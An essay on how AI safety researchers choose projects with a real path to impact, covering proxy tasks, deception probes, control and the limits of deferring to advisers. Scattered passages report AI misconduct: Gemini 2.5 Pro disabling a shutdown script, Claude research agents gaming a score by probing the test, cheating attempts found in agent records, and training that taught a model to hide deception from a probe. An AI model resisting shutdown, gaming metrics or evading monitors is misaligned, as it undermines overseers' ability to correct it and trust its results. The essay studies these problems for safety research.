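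*Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform* offers a more modest defence of research without a finished plan. Vaintrob argues that nobody can work out from first principles how a study of creativity in image generators will lead to saving the world. He would rather researchers learn more about AI now and use that knowledge to make better plans later. This defence requires less faith than Ngo's, because it depends only on some of the knowledge being useful to the people who make those plans.

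### What the history of science can show

Ngo's first claim is easy to illustrate. The people who did the following research weren't trying to produce the later use:

| Research | Later use | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's theorem about remainders (1640) | RSA encryption (1977) | 337 years |
| Einstein's theory of how light and atoms interact (1917) | The laser (1960) | 43 years |
| A study of bacteria in Yellowstone's hot springs (1969) | A practical method of copying DNA (1988) | 19 years |
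| The discovery of nuclear fission (1938) | The atomic bomb (1945) | 7 years |

But the table contains only successes, because research that led nowhere is mostly forgotten. Newton, for example, wrote about a million words on alchemy, with the same intelligence and curiosity that he brought to mechanics, and they led nowhere. In the late nineteenth century, several leading physicists spent years on the theory that atoms are knotted rings in an invisible fluid. The fluid doesn't exist, though the work helped start the mathematical study of knots.

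Two American studies from the 1960s tried to measure the value of undirected research and got very different answers. Project Hindsight, for the Department of Defense, traced the origins of 20 weapons systems over roughly two decades and attributed only 0.3% of the key steps to undirected science. The TRACES study, for the National Science Foundation, looked back about fifty years at the origins of five inventions, including the video recorder and the contraceptive pill, and attributed about 70% of the key steps to research with no practical aim. The sponsors may have got the answers they wanted, but undirected research also appears more valuable when its effects are traced over a longer period.

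Both studies started from successful inventions and worked backwards, so they could not find research that led nowhere. In medicine, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003) started from the research instead. They took 101 papers from leading basic-science journals of 1979–1983, all of which had clearly promised a new treatment or way of preventing disease, and checked what had come of them about twenty years later. Twenty-seven of the findings had reached a published randomised trial. Five were in licensed use, and only one of those was widely used.

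This research was directed, since each paper named an application. The results give Ngo some support, because they show that a stated path to impact is a poor guide even when experts state it in a good journal. They also show how rarely promising basic research is put to use within two decades, which is bad news for anyone who hopes that less directed research will make AI safe by then. One commenter on Wentworth's post thought the odds in AI were similar, guessing that at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine-learning conference contribute nothing towards human-level AI.

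History therefore supports paying some people to follow their curiosity, as long as there are many of them and plenty of time. The field has about 600 full-time technical researchers, some of whom expect advanced AI within a few years, so it may have too few people and too little time.

### Two weeks to find something

Google DeepMind's interpretability team accepts much of Ngo's point. It thinks basic science may well produce the largest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to pursue it, though its members disagree about how much. But it believes too many interpretability researchers already choose curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it. It also thinks recognising a great idea is harder than persevering with one.

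Its compromise is to let people explore for a limited time, which the team tries to keep to about two weeks. Researchers begin with something that resembles an important feature of future systems, such as a current model that reasons at length, and follow their interests without having to justify each step. Every few days they stop to ask whether they have found anything. At the end, they look for a task on which their findings make a measurable difference, and they may choose one to suit what they found. If they can't find one, they may extend the time once, ideally after discussing the decision with someone outside the project.

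Two weeks is very short compared with the 23 years Darwin took to publish *On the Origin of Species* after returning from the voyage of the *Beagle*, but the team applies the rule flexibly. It lets people continue if they see signs of progress or still have ideas, and it allows longer periods for slow kinds of research. It also counts a correct prediction as a result. For example, a researcher who thinks a model represents something in a certain way can predict what will happen when they alter that representation, then test the prediction. Newton's theory would have done very well on this measure, since Edmond Halley used it to predict the return of a comet, but it would have done badly on the team's other requirement, that the understanding should connect to a larger goal.

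One commenter suggested relaxing the rule further, so that researchers could continue without a measurable task if they could explain why one was hard to find and why the work was still worthwhile. This would protect a future Darwin, but also researchers who wrongly believe their work is as important as his.

The Google DeepMind team admits that Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic, which studied Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, has succeeded with fewer restrictions. Lindsey's team starts with an interesting question and tries whatever comes to mind until it understands what is going on, using measurable tasks mainly to check the answer at the end. The Google DeepMind team considers Lindsey's team unusually good at this and doubts that most readers could copy it. Yogesh would object that even the final check favours findings that improve a score over those that explain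 something. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both sides miss something, but agrees that progress depends on grounding the work in what models actually do.

### Where the disagreements lie

Much of this dispute comes down to how sudden the danger will be and how much time is left. An invented example shows how the two interact. Suppose a practical project has a 10% chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, but only works if there is no sudden jump in ability. A fundamental project has a 1% chance of cutting the risk by five points, with or without a jump, but only if it finishes in time. If q is the chance of a jump and t is the chance that there is enough time, their expected values in percentage points are:

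- Practical project: 0.1 × (1 − q)
- Fundamental project: 0.05 × t

With unlimited time, the fundamental project is better if the chance of a jump is above 50%. If the project has only a 20% chance of being finished in time, it is better only if the chance of a jump is above 90%. So someone can agree with Soares about the jump and still choose practical work because they expect advanced AI soon.

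Wentworth said that if the world had about ten times longer than it seems to have, interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems. Google DeepMind treats the likely shortage of time as a reason to work on problems that resemble today's. Benson-Tilsen concludes instead that stopping research on making AI more capable is more important than working on alignment.

Evidence about suddenness will accumulate as models improve, but the remaining disagreement, over whether anyone can plan for insight, may last longer. Wentworth thinks insight depends mostly on ability and would recruit for that. Benson-Tilsen thinks people can practise by proposing complete designs for a safe AI and working out why each must fail, five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. Ngo favours following curiosity, while Google DeepMind limits curiosity-driven work to about two weeks at a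 time. None of them has much evidence that their approach produces more discoveries. Lindsey's team and Google DeepMind's now study similar models under different rules. Comparing their findings in a few years would be a crude test, but it would be more useful than further argument from historical examples such as Newton.

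## How to test whether a project has a path to impact

Someone choosing a project now can't wait a few years for that comparison. But they can look for signs that a project has no path to impact, and they can plan the work so that they find out early if it won't be useful.

### Signs of a missing path

The clearest sign that a project has no path to impact is that nobody can name a person or team who would use the result. "AI companies" is too vague an answer, because a method for checking models before release is only useful to the people who do those checks. But users sometimes appear later. Researchers wrote for years about models that behave well because they recognise a test, though according to Google DeepMind, hardly anyone had observed this before 2025. The early work had no users until models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out.

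A project is also suspect if no result would change a decision. If the student would write another paper on the same method whether the experiment worked or failed, the experiment probably doesn't matter much. A replication can pass this test even if people expect it to succeed and a success would change nothing, because a failure could undo several decisions at once. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is small, so the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%, which would still be low.

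It can be a sign of no path to impact when a paper mentions safety only in its introduction and its experiments would have been the same without any interest in safety, but this is also true of some relevant experiments. In a project that Google DeepMind supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a model trained to reason in writing with the model it was built from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The original model could do this fairly well when given a signal for when to do it. The comparison isn't about safety, but it helps to explain what reasoning training adds to a model, which matters to anyone trying to predict how reasoning models will behave.

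A metric with no known link to risk is a warning sign, as reconstruction error was for SAEs. But researchers may find the link during the project. Christina Lu led a project in Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic that began with the vague question of what "the Assistant", the character a chatbot plays, is. After a month or two of trying things, the team noticed that the main direction of variation in its data seemed to correspond to the Assistant. The amount of variation along a direction doesn't measure risk, but here it led the team to ask whether strengthening this direction would make a model harder to jailbreak, which does bear on risk.

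Another sign is that nobody has tried a simple method. Google DeepMind's team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. A study of the model's activations would have taken far more work and might have taught them no more. The lack of a comparison with a simple method matters less when the aim is to explain something rather than offer a better method. Venhoff and Arcuschin, for example, had little need to show that their way of comparing two models was the best available.

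Finally, the justification may keep changing while the project stays the same. Wentworth's Carol does this when she finds a new reason for work she has already chosen. But people who are exploring honestly also change their minds about what the work is for. When Google DeepMind's team read records of Gemini 3 Pro's training, it tentatively aimed to discover strange behaviour and to find out whether this kind of training teaches models to recognise tests, and it was ready to replace either aim. A new reason is more believable if it changes what the researcher does next.

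### From a theory of change to a proxy task

Google DeepMind's procedure tries to catch these problems before they cost much time. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang followed it in a project that the team supervised through MATS:

1. They started from a theory of change. If developers had more control over what a model learns from further training, they could make safer models.
2. They chose a North Star, a stepping-stone goal that, if reached, would clearly help advanced AI go well. Training data sometimes contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove, such as hints that tell a capable model it is in training. Their North Star was to control what a model learns even when the cue stays in.
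3. They turned this into a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that should track progress towards the North Star. They put a misleading cue in every training example and tried to stop the model learning it without changing the data.
4. They looked for a method that worked. The team's advice is to begin with the simplest ones, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's reasoning, training a linear probe or starting the model's answer for it with words like "My secret plan is". Researchers should invent something new only when these fail. Casademunt and Juang went through several unsuccessful ideas before they found that they could remove the unwanted concepts from the model's activations.
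5. Throughout a project, researchers should try to break their own proxy. They ask how someone could do well on the task without getting any closer to the North Star, and test the method on different data. If the task no longer tracks the goal, they change it.

The most important check comes at the third step, when researchers should ask whether success on the proxy task would make them believe they had made progress towards the North Star. If it wouldn't, they need a different proxy task.

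Some invented figures show what this question is getting at. Suppose a method has a 10% chance of being one that would work on future systems. A method that would work passes the proxy task 90% of the time, but the task is easy, so a method that wouldn't work passes 80% of the time. The chance that a method which has passed is a good one is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.11

The researcher's belief should rise only from 10% to 11%. If only 10% of the bad methods could pass, it should rise to 50%. So a good proxy task is one that bad methods usually fail, however well the good ones do on it.

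Exploratory projects begin without a proxy task. The Google DeepMind team gives them about two weeks, and at the end researchers look for a proxy task to validate their findings. The team advises against starting with toy models, very small language models or models trained to misbehave, because researchers may spend the time studying quirks that other models don't share. It doesn't rule out projects on these models, but it wants them to have a more convincing North Star and proxy task.

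The validating task also has to matter to people outside interpretability. Saying that an SAE feature seems to represent awareness of being tested is weak evidence, and showing that changing the feature makes the model blackmail people more often is better. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando ran a test of this kind on the features that signal whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. Altering these features made the model either invent answers when it would otherwise have admitted ignorance or say "I don't know" to easy questions.

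The team often recommends that beginners combine the two approaches by choosing a tentative proxy task, exploring for a few days, and then deciding whether to keep the task.

### How a proxy comes apart from the goal

Even a good proxy task gets worse as people optimise for it (Goodhart's law). Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only checks whether a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss every model that lies without saying so. A researcher who keeps whichever version scores best will tend to end up with a detector like this, because looking for a phrase is easier than recognising deception.

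Luck has a similar effect. Suppose a useless method has a 5% chance of passing a test by accident. If a researcher tries 50 useless variants, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A pass is then almost no evidence that the method works, even though nobody has cheated. Fresh test data will usually expose a lucky result, but it won't expose the phrase-spotting detector if it contains the same phrases. Researchers therefore need data that differs in the ways that matter for the goal.

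### An audit of an invented project

Suppose a student has one small open model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They ask it 1,000 factual questions twice, telling it to be honest the first time and to lie the second. They then train a linear probe on the model's activations to distinguish the two sets of answers. On new questions the probe scores 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In the introduction to their paper, the student writes that future AI systems may deceive their developers and calls the probe a step towards catching such deception.

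Real papers come close to this. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a 1.5-billion-parameter model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the structure of the prompts rather than anything specific to deception.

The student's theory of change is sound, because developers would benefit greatly from knowing when a model is deceiving them. The first problem is whether the result holds. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained similar probes on four models from Google's Gemma 3 family. When told to lie, the models gave the correct answer anyway in 29–41% of cases. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 0.998 when the model lied as instructed and 0.999 when it answered correctly anyway. The probe was apparently detecting the instruction to lie, or perhaps an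 intention to follow it, rather than the lie itself.

The result also generalises poorly. On the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, Kumar's probe for factual lies scored only 0.147 on a dataset in which models contradict their own beliefs, much worse than guessing. The probe fell to about chance when the model was asked to talk like a pirate or in seven other styles. That problem was fixable, since a probe trained on four of the styles scored about 0.98 on the other four. Generalising across different kinds of deception is harder. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a standard probe scored 0.374 on one honesty test. Training it with instructions about lying under pressure raised the score to 0.697, although they picked those instructions after seeing which worked best. They advise organisations to decide which kind of deception they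 are worried about and build a probe for it.

None of these datasets clearly contains the kind of deception that the student's introduction describes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may seem to be deceiving its owner, but it may just have learned that whining gets the door open. That explanation becomes more likely if the dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical. A model that lies on request may likewise be following an instruction or playing a part. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so that an apparent lie is an honest answer. Until researchers have examples they can label with confidence, they can't find out whether a probe detects strategic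 deception.

Adoption is the next problem. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and the probe catches 95% of deceptive answers but also flags 1% of honest ones. In a million answers, it would catch 95 deceptive ones and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. A company might still use the probe to choose answers for a second check, but it couldn't act on the alarms alone.

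Using the probe might not reduce the risk either, since training a model against a warning signal can teach it to hide the signal. Kumar cites an experiment in which training lowered a probe's scores to chance while the model kept deceiving. The student's counterfactual impact is also small, because *Rift*, Kumar's paper and Natarajan and colleagues' paper all appeared between February and June 2026.

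The student could keep the probe and change nearly everything around it:

| | Original project | Redesigned project |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | Detecting deception makes advanced AI safer | Developers who know that a coding agent has misreported its work can check it before relying on it |
| North Star | Detect deception in future systems | Detect knowingly false reports by future agents |
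| Proxy task | Tell apart answers given under two instructions | Spot false claims to have run tests on code, without access to the logs |
| Simple methods to compare | None | Ask the agent directly; have another model read its work; train a classifier on the text alone |
| Attempts to break the proxy | New questions in the same format | New writing styles, new kinds of false report and other models |
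| Reason to stop | None | The probe adds nothing to the simple methods |

The new proxy task resembles one that Google DeepMind suggests, detecting lies that models tell in natural settings, such as when someone asks whether they faked a test. The logs show whether a report was false, but not whether the agent knew it or was trying to mislead anyone. The student could learn more about that by telling the agent in some runs that a reviewer will read the logs. If the false reports mostly disappear in those runs, they probably depend on what the agent expects the reviewer to find out.

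Collecting these examples would take up most of the project, which is probably the right use of the time. Smith and colleagues consider the lack of good tests the main obstacle to progress on detecting deception, so the examples could be useful to other researchers even if the probe failed. Google DeepMind has doubts about even this kind of proxy task, and thinks it would be reasonable to leave lie detection alone until someone finds better examples. A student with one small model and one summer might do best to run the original project as practice and describe it as practice.

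### What experiments can't check

The redesigned project could show that a probe catches false reports by today's agents, but not that a far more capable system with plans of its own would have similar activations, or that false reports are among the failures most worth preventing.

Joe Carlsmith, who has written a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem, distinguishes between empirical and conceptual alignment research. Empirical research is like most biology or physics. People may disagree about what a result means, but they can test the predictions that follow from their interpretations. People have to rely on conceptual research before any experiment can check it. Carlsmith's examples include descriptions of how AI might cause a catastrophe, overall safety strategies and the early proposals for supervising AI through debate. The only way to evaluate such work is to think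 and argue about it. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record at this, because disagreements in philosophy and futurism last a very long time.

By this definition, every theory of change is partly conceptual. An experiment can show the student whether the probe works on the proxy task, but the step from the proxy task to a safer future system rests on an argument. Two researchers who disagree about whether ability will jump suddenly could both follow Google DeepMind's procedure perfectly and still choose North Stars that the other considers useless.

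Conceptual research is still worth doing, partly because some of it becomes testable later. This happened with the idea that a model might behave well only to pass its training. Carlsmith hopes that mostly empirical work will be enough to build AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best people, but expects that making superintelligence safe will require a good deal more conceptual work.

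### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now do much of the work of running experiments, which makes choosing the right experiments more important. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. The figure covers all of Anthropic's AI research, not just safety. It comes from an index that Anthropic based on internal records, such as Slack messages, and calls a prototype.

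Human researchers are also losing their advantage in choosing what to do next. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. But a good next step doesn't help if the project has no path to impact.

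Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, show what can happen when AI agents optimise a proxy. They gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, which stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The score was

(a − w) / (s − w)

Here w is the weak model's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct answers, and a is its accuracy when it learns from the weak model. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak model, and 1 means it did as well as it does with correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

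The agents also found ways to score well that none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed their answer to a single test question, resubmitted everything and checked whether the score went up to find the correct answer. On maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, so they didn't need the weak model. Tricks like this even worked on the harder problems that the researchers had set aside to catch them.

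The agents' best method worked on new kinds of task. But when Wen and colleagues tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied it badly. They conclude that designing good measures is becoming the hard part of alignment research, rather than having ideas and running experiments.

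Anthropic's later study, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, had better results. Claude worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time. On deception, its methods closed 85% of the gap between a small open model's scores and perfect scores, compared with 20% for methods proposed by six experienced researchers. Claude had an advantage, since the researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results. But its best methods also worked on tests it had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so it can be reasonable to start with a small model if someone then checks a larger one.

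In one run, Claude made more than 150 attempts at reducing deception. If each had been a useless method with a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would almost certainly have passed, which is why the unseen tests were important. Anthropic also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work. It acknowledges that its benchmarks are only stand-ins for real misbehaviour, and that some failures may be too rare or too new for any benchmark to cover.

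A person who chooses the wrong measure might waste a year on it, but agents can pursue the same measure much faster and produce far more results that look like progress. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, and The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 12% of the computing power for AI-run research went to safety in a sample week in July. How much good that safety research does depends heavily on the measures people give the agents.

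### Whether the tests improve the choice of projects

There is little evidence that any of these tests lead people to choose better projects. Google DeepMind's evidence is its own experience. The team changed course on SAEs, and it says its study of Gemini's training records was much less productive before it had a North Star. But nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without the procedure. Lindsey's team is a counterexample, because Google DeepMind accepts that the study of the Assistant might have gone nowhere if the researchers had tried to set proxy tasks at the beginning.

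The largest trial of a similar idea took place outside AI. For years, British research funders required applicants to explain how their work would benefit society or the economy, in a section called Pathways to Impact. The national funding body, UK Research and Innovation, dropped the requirement from 1 March 2020. According to an internal memo quoted in the introduction to Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela's *Exiting the Pathway* (2020), the requirement had helped to change research culture, but in most cases the information did not lead to better funding decisions. But *Exiting the Pathway* argues that such statements can be meaningful, and sets out a framework for assessing them.

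One reason for the disappointing result is that applicants made things up. For *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact*, Chubb and Watermeyer interviewed senior academics in Britain and Australia about these statements. According to Times Higher Education, the 50 interviewees considered it normal to exaggerate. Ma (2020), in *Works of fiction*, studied statements from Irish grant applications and found that they favoured short-term effects, partly because researchers usually can't predict what their work will lead to.

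The British experience is a poor guide to how the tests would work in private use. A student deciding how to spend the next year has much less reason to tell a good story than a grant applicant does, and would mostly be harmed by it. The British requirement also asked applicants for a plan, without making them name a result that would end the project. The experience does suggest that conferences and funders would gain little from requiring a statement unless someone checked it.

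Navaie has proposed a more formal set of standards for alignment research, with scores for things like independent checks and honest reporting of uncertainty. In a trial on eight papers, the scores were consistent enough to show that people can apply the standards. Navaie doesn't claim that the standards improve research. To test whether they do, a programme like MATS could ask half its fellows to set a proxy task and a reason to stop before they begin. Two years later, reviewers who don't know which fellows did this could judge all the projects. To decide which projects had reduced the risk, the reviewers would still need their own theories of change.

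## Forming an independent view and taking advice

Anyone choosing a project has to get a theory of change from somewhere, and so would reviewers. Rogers-Smith's warning came with advice to keep developing your own views and to talk to people who know the field better. Doing both is harder than it sounds, because those people often disagree with one another.

### What makes a view independent

A person has an independent view of what would reduce risk if they can defend it by argument, without citing who else holds it. Researchers usually call this an inside view. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* adds that the view should have depth, so that someone who questions any step is likely to find more reasoning behind it.

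Someone can agree with all their colleagues that interpretability is valuable and still have an independent view, if they can explain why it is valuable. A contrarian who dismisses interpretability because it is fashionable doesn't have an independent view, since that opinion still depends on what other people think.

An all-things-considered judgement also gives weight to other people's beliefs. Suppose a student works through the steps and concludes that a method has a 20% chance of working on future systems, but three researchers with far more experience say 60%. The student might use 45% when deciding whether to accept a job, but their own argument still supports 20%.

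Keeping the two figures apart helps prevent information cascades, as Nanda explains in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022). One person works on a problem because an expert thinks it matters. A second person wouldn't trust the expert alone, but joins because two people now believe in the problem. A third sees three believers, although only the expert examined the question.

Deferring to others can still be reasonable. In *Concrete Advice for Forming Inside Views on AI Safety*, Nanda (2022) predicts that a majority vote of five respected alignment researchers would be right more often than the vast majority of independent views. He points out that people find their own views compelling, yet those views contradict each other, so many must be wrong. He tries hard to form his own views but defers a lot when he makes big decisions.

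Rohin Shah replied that being right more often is mostly beside the point for a researcher. An example in his career FAQ could almost explain Rogers-Smith's phrase "random robustness" research. A newcomer asks an expert what to work on, and the expert says "probably robustness of neural networks", reducing a detailed picture of the risks and possible solutions to a few words. The newcomer starts a robustness project straight away and improves a kind of robustness the expert didn't mean, which does nothing for alignment.

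Shah thinks the newcomer should first work out how solving robustness would reduce the risk. They might still decide that impact regularisation, which discourages an AI from causing large side effects, is more valuable. The expert is more likely to be right about which topic matters more. But Shah supposes that the newcomer has a 1% chance of making valuable progress on robustness without the expert's reasons, and a 50% chance on impact regularisation, which they understand. Robustness would have to be 50 times as valuable to make up for the lower chance of progress.

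Shah chose both percentages for illustration, and the conclusion depends on them. If the newcomer had a 10% chance on robustness, the topic would only have to be five times as valuable. Shah also mentions a third option, carrying out the expert's project with the expert as mentor, which would probably do more good directly than either of the others.

Nanda largely accepted the criticism, and had made a similar point himself. If ten good researchers all believe different things, an outsider should give each a 10% chance of being right, but will get much more research done by picking one at random and adopting that person's view completely. This works for the field as a whole only if newcomers spread out among the ten. If nearly all pick the most famous one, hardly anyone tests the other nine views.

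### Writing the argument down

Nanda's main exercise for thinking from first principles takes an hour. You write out the case for your work in a blank document, then go back over everything that seems confusing or doubtful and list the counter-arguments. It can help to start with one large claim, break it into smaller ones, and then break those down too.

Suppose a student is considering a project on control, which means getting useful work safely out of a model that may be untrustworthy. A weaker model that people do trust would read the stronger one's code and look for sabotage. After an hour, the student's argument might look like this:

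| Claim | Why the student believes it |
|---|---|
| Companies will give important work to models they can't fully trust | Several have reported that their agents broke instructions, and they still use agents |
| The weaker model will catch enough of the sabotage | One paper found this, but the student hasn't checked how |
| Companies will pay for the extra checking | No reason yet |
| Nobody else is about to do the same project | A friend said so |

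In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020), Buck Shlegeris, who later helped found Redwood Research, compares such gaps to a feature of a program that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician can type "sorry" in place of a step, and the program accepts the step for now and checks the rest. Shlegeris wants people to know where their gaps are, but doesn't expect them to fill every one. Someone who has written "I believe this because my friend said so" can keep believing it, but now knows what kind of news should change their mind.

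Shlegeris learned this from his own experience. He first accepted the case for AI safety research because superintelligence would be a big deal and nobody knew how to give it a good goal. He thought this was a full argument, but later realised it was a sketch that skipped three objections: AI might gain power gradually, some other drastic change might come first, or it might be too early to do useful technical work. He thinks all three have good answers, and he still believed the conclusion ten years later.

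He has met researchers with the same problem. He once asked one how their project would make powerful AI easier to align if it went as well as possible, and the researcher hadn't really thought about it.

Breaking a claim into parts takes judgement. Shah finds it a good way to measure how detailed your view is, because you can see how far you get before you have to defer to others. He is less sure that it helps beginners build a view, because the hard part is finding the right pieces, and their first attempts will be bad. Even he and Shlegeris divide the case for AI safety differently. Shlegeris also warns that, outside mathematics, weighing many separate arguments is often better than relying on one long chain.

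### Learning how other people think

The student could fill some of the gaps by talking to people who have thought about them. Nanda usually starts by asking why, concretely, a person's research reduces existential risk from AI. He then repeats the answer in his own words and asks what he has got wrong. People find it easier to correct a summary than to explain a whole theory, and it's hard to summarise something you haven't understood. Rogers-Smith recommends continuing until you could describe the view to someone else.

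The aim at this stage is to understand the view before judging it. If a step looks doubtful, Nanda suggests assuming for now that it holds and seeing what follows. Otherwise it is easy to agree with a familiar idea without noticing its flaws, or to reject a strange one before hearing the reasons for it.

Once you understand two people's views, you can look for the premise they disagree about. Nanda looks for claims where changing someone's mind would change what they work on. You may also find that the two people don't disagree at all. One researcher may study a topic because they think it's the most important, and another because they enjoy it or are good at it. The second researcher's choice is little evidence that the topic matters.

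A few questions deserve far more work than a conversation. Holden Karnofsky, in *Minimal-trust investigations* (2021), recommends occasionally suspending all trust in other people's judgement and examining one claim until you can keep up with the experts on it. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and his main example is its research on insecticide-treated bednets. The usual case for them is that randomised trials showed that nets reduce malaria, and a net costs a few dollars.

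Karnofsky read the standard review of the bed net trials and many of the original papers. In some trials, staff had visited homes daily or weekly to make sure people used the nets, which modern charities don't do. The latest trial had finished in 2001, and none had tested the long-lasting nets that charities now hand out. GiveWell therefore had to find out how many people use their nets and whether mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide. In at least one case, supposed evidence that nets worked came from malaria estimates that already assumed they did.

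The case for bednets held up fairly well, and Karnofsky says he learned less from this investigation than from his others. The trials were sound. His doubts were mostly about the second link in the chain set out earlier, which was whether the trial results would carry over to different nets, used differently, many years later.

Karnofsky estimates that 99% of what he believes still depends on trusting someone. His investigations help him decide whom to trust. He studies a small part of a subject in depth, looks for people who reason well about that part, and gives their opinions more weight on the rest of it. He prefers people who respond thoughtfully over people who simply agree with him. For the second claim in the table, the student with the control project could rerun the paper's experiment and then see which advisers already know its weaknesses.

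### Who needs an independent view

People who choose research directions have the most need of an independent view. The 2022 guide distinguishes research leads, who add value mainly by picking good projects, from contributors, who add it mainly by carrying them out quickly. DeepMind was happy to talk to would-be contributors who knew only the basics, such as why an AI with almost any goal might resist being switched off, but they would have to trust DeepMind to choose valuable research. A future PhD student needs to think fairly carefully about alignment before choosing a topic.

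A commenter on *Dangers of deference* argues that researchers who want to make new discoveries should be especially wary of deferring on the subject they specialise in, because it could stop them noticing a flaw that everyone else has missed. The commenter adds that scientists benefit from exploring widely early in their careers, so they may need to put off deferring on many other subjects too. Nanda thought it was much more important for an interpretability researcher to have a view on how interpretability could reduce AI risk than on when advanced AI would arrive. Shah agreed, but only for people who have already chosen interpretability, since choosing it takes a broader view.

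Engineers may have the least need for an independent view. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Shah for 80,000 Hours, reports that the main bottleneck for Shah's team at Google DeepMind is now getting obviously useful safety features into Gemini, a product with hundreds of interacting constraints, rather than a lack of ideas. A good engineer could help with that without a theory of how AI might cause a catastrophe. But they would still have to choose the team, and a team with a poor theory of change would waste their work.

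For everyone else, forming a view is slow. Nanda first took the advice to think for himself to mean that he had to work out, alone and before graduating, whether AI safety was a real problem and which research was best. The stress almost made him give up on the field. He made progress by doing three internships and asking everyone he met how their work mattered. After more than a year of full-time safety research, he was still very confused, and he suggests spending about 10% of one's time on these questions in the long run.

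Shah's experience was nearly the opposite. He formed his views by shutting himself in his room for months to read and think, and he believes that trying to contribute to safety did little to shape them. He says practical work teaches people about their own topic, but nobody can run experiments on AI that doesn't exist yet.

### What experienced researchers can offer

Advice from senior researchers is most useful where the knowledge is hard to write down. A researcher makes many small decisions every day, such as which odd result to follow up, and Nanda thinks a mentor's main job is to give a beginner the ideas needed to make them well. He credits much of his own progress in interpretability to being able to ask questions of Chris Olah, who led the work at Anthropic. But when a commenter on *What's the causal effect of a PhD?* claimed that a student's research taste depends entirely on their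 adviser's taste and availability, Shah replied that a PhD might improve it in other ways.

Experienced people can also warn beginners about dead ends. Goodfellow could have told a student working on a defence against small changes to images that he and his co-authors had meant such changes as a toy problem, and Carlini could have broken the defence within two days. But such warnings can be wrong. Segerie's friends had tried the idea behind sparse autoencoders without success, and might reasonably have advised against a method that later worked better than Segerie expected.

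Advice about which direction matters is much less reliable, because researchers disagree about it. Rogers-Smith's remark that most alignment researchers dismiss most of each other's work was only an impression, and no survey seems to have tested it. But *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 AI safety experts, found that the field was more divided than outsiders might guess, with more opposition to its standard views than the interviewer had expected.

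The people already quoted here would have given a newcomer incompatible advice. In 2023, Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* listed scalable oversight among the three most promising kinds of alignment research. It also listed Wentworth's theory of shared concepts among the directions that newcomers overrate. Wentworth dismissed scalable oversight, while Soares thought Wentworth's theory was one of the few plans worth having.

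Mentors naturally favour their own agendas, which they chose for reasons they thought were good, and they need people to work on them. Transformer quotes two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, on why language researchers took up mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

Even encouragement from someone with nothing to gain can mislead. Nanda thinks nearly every safety researcher with an idea for an agenda should get money and helpers, including those whose agendas he considers worthless. So when a senior researcher says a project is worth doing, they may only mean that somebody should try it.

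Advice also goes out of date. When Nanda joined Anthropic to work on interpretability, he thought it had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal. By July 2025, according to Wiblin, he saw a high chance of it being a medium big deal. A student who had started a PhD on fully reverse-engineering neural networks because of the earlier view would want to know that he had changed his mind.

### When more advisers help

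Asking several people is the obvious remedy for one adviser's mistakes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five advisers has a 60% chance of picking the right one. If they judge independently, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

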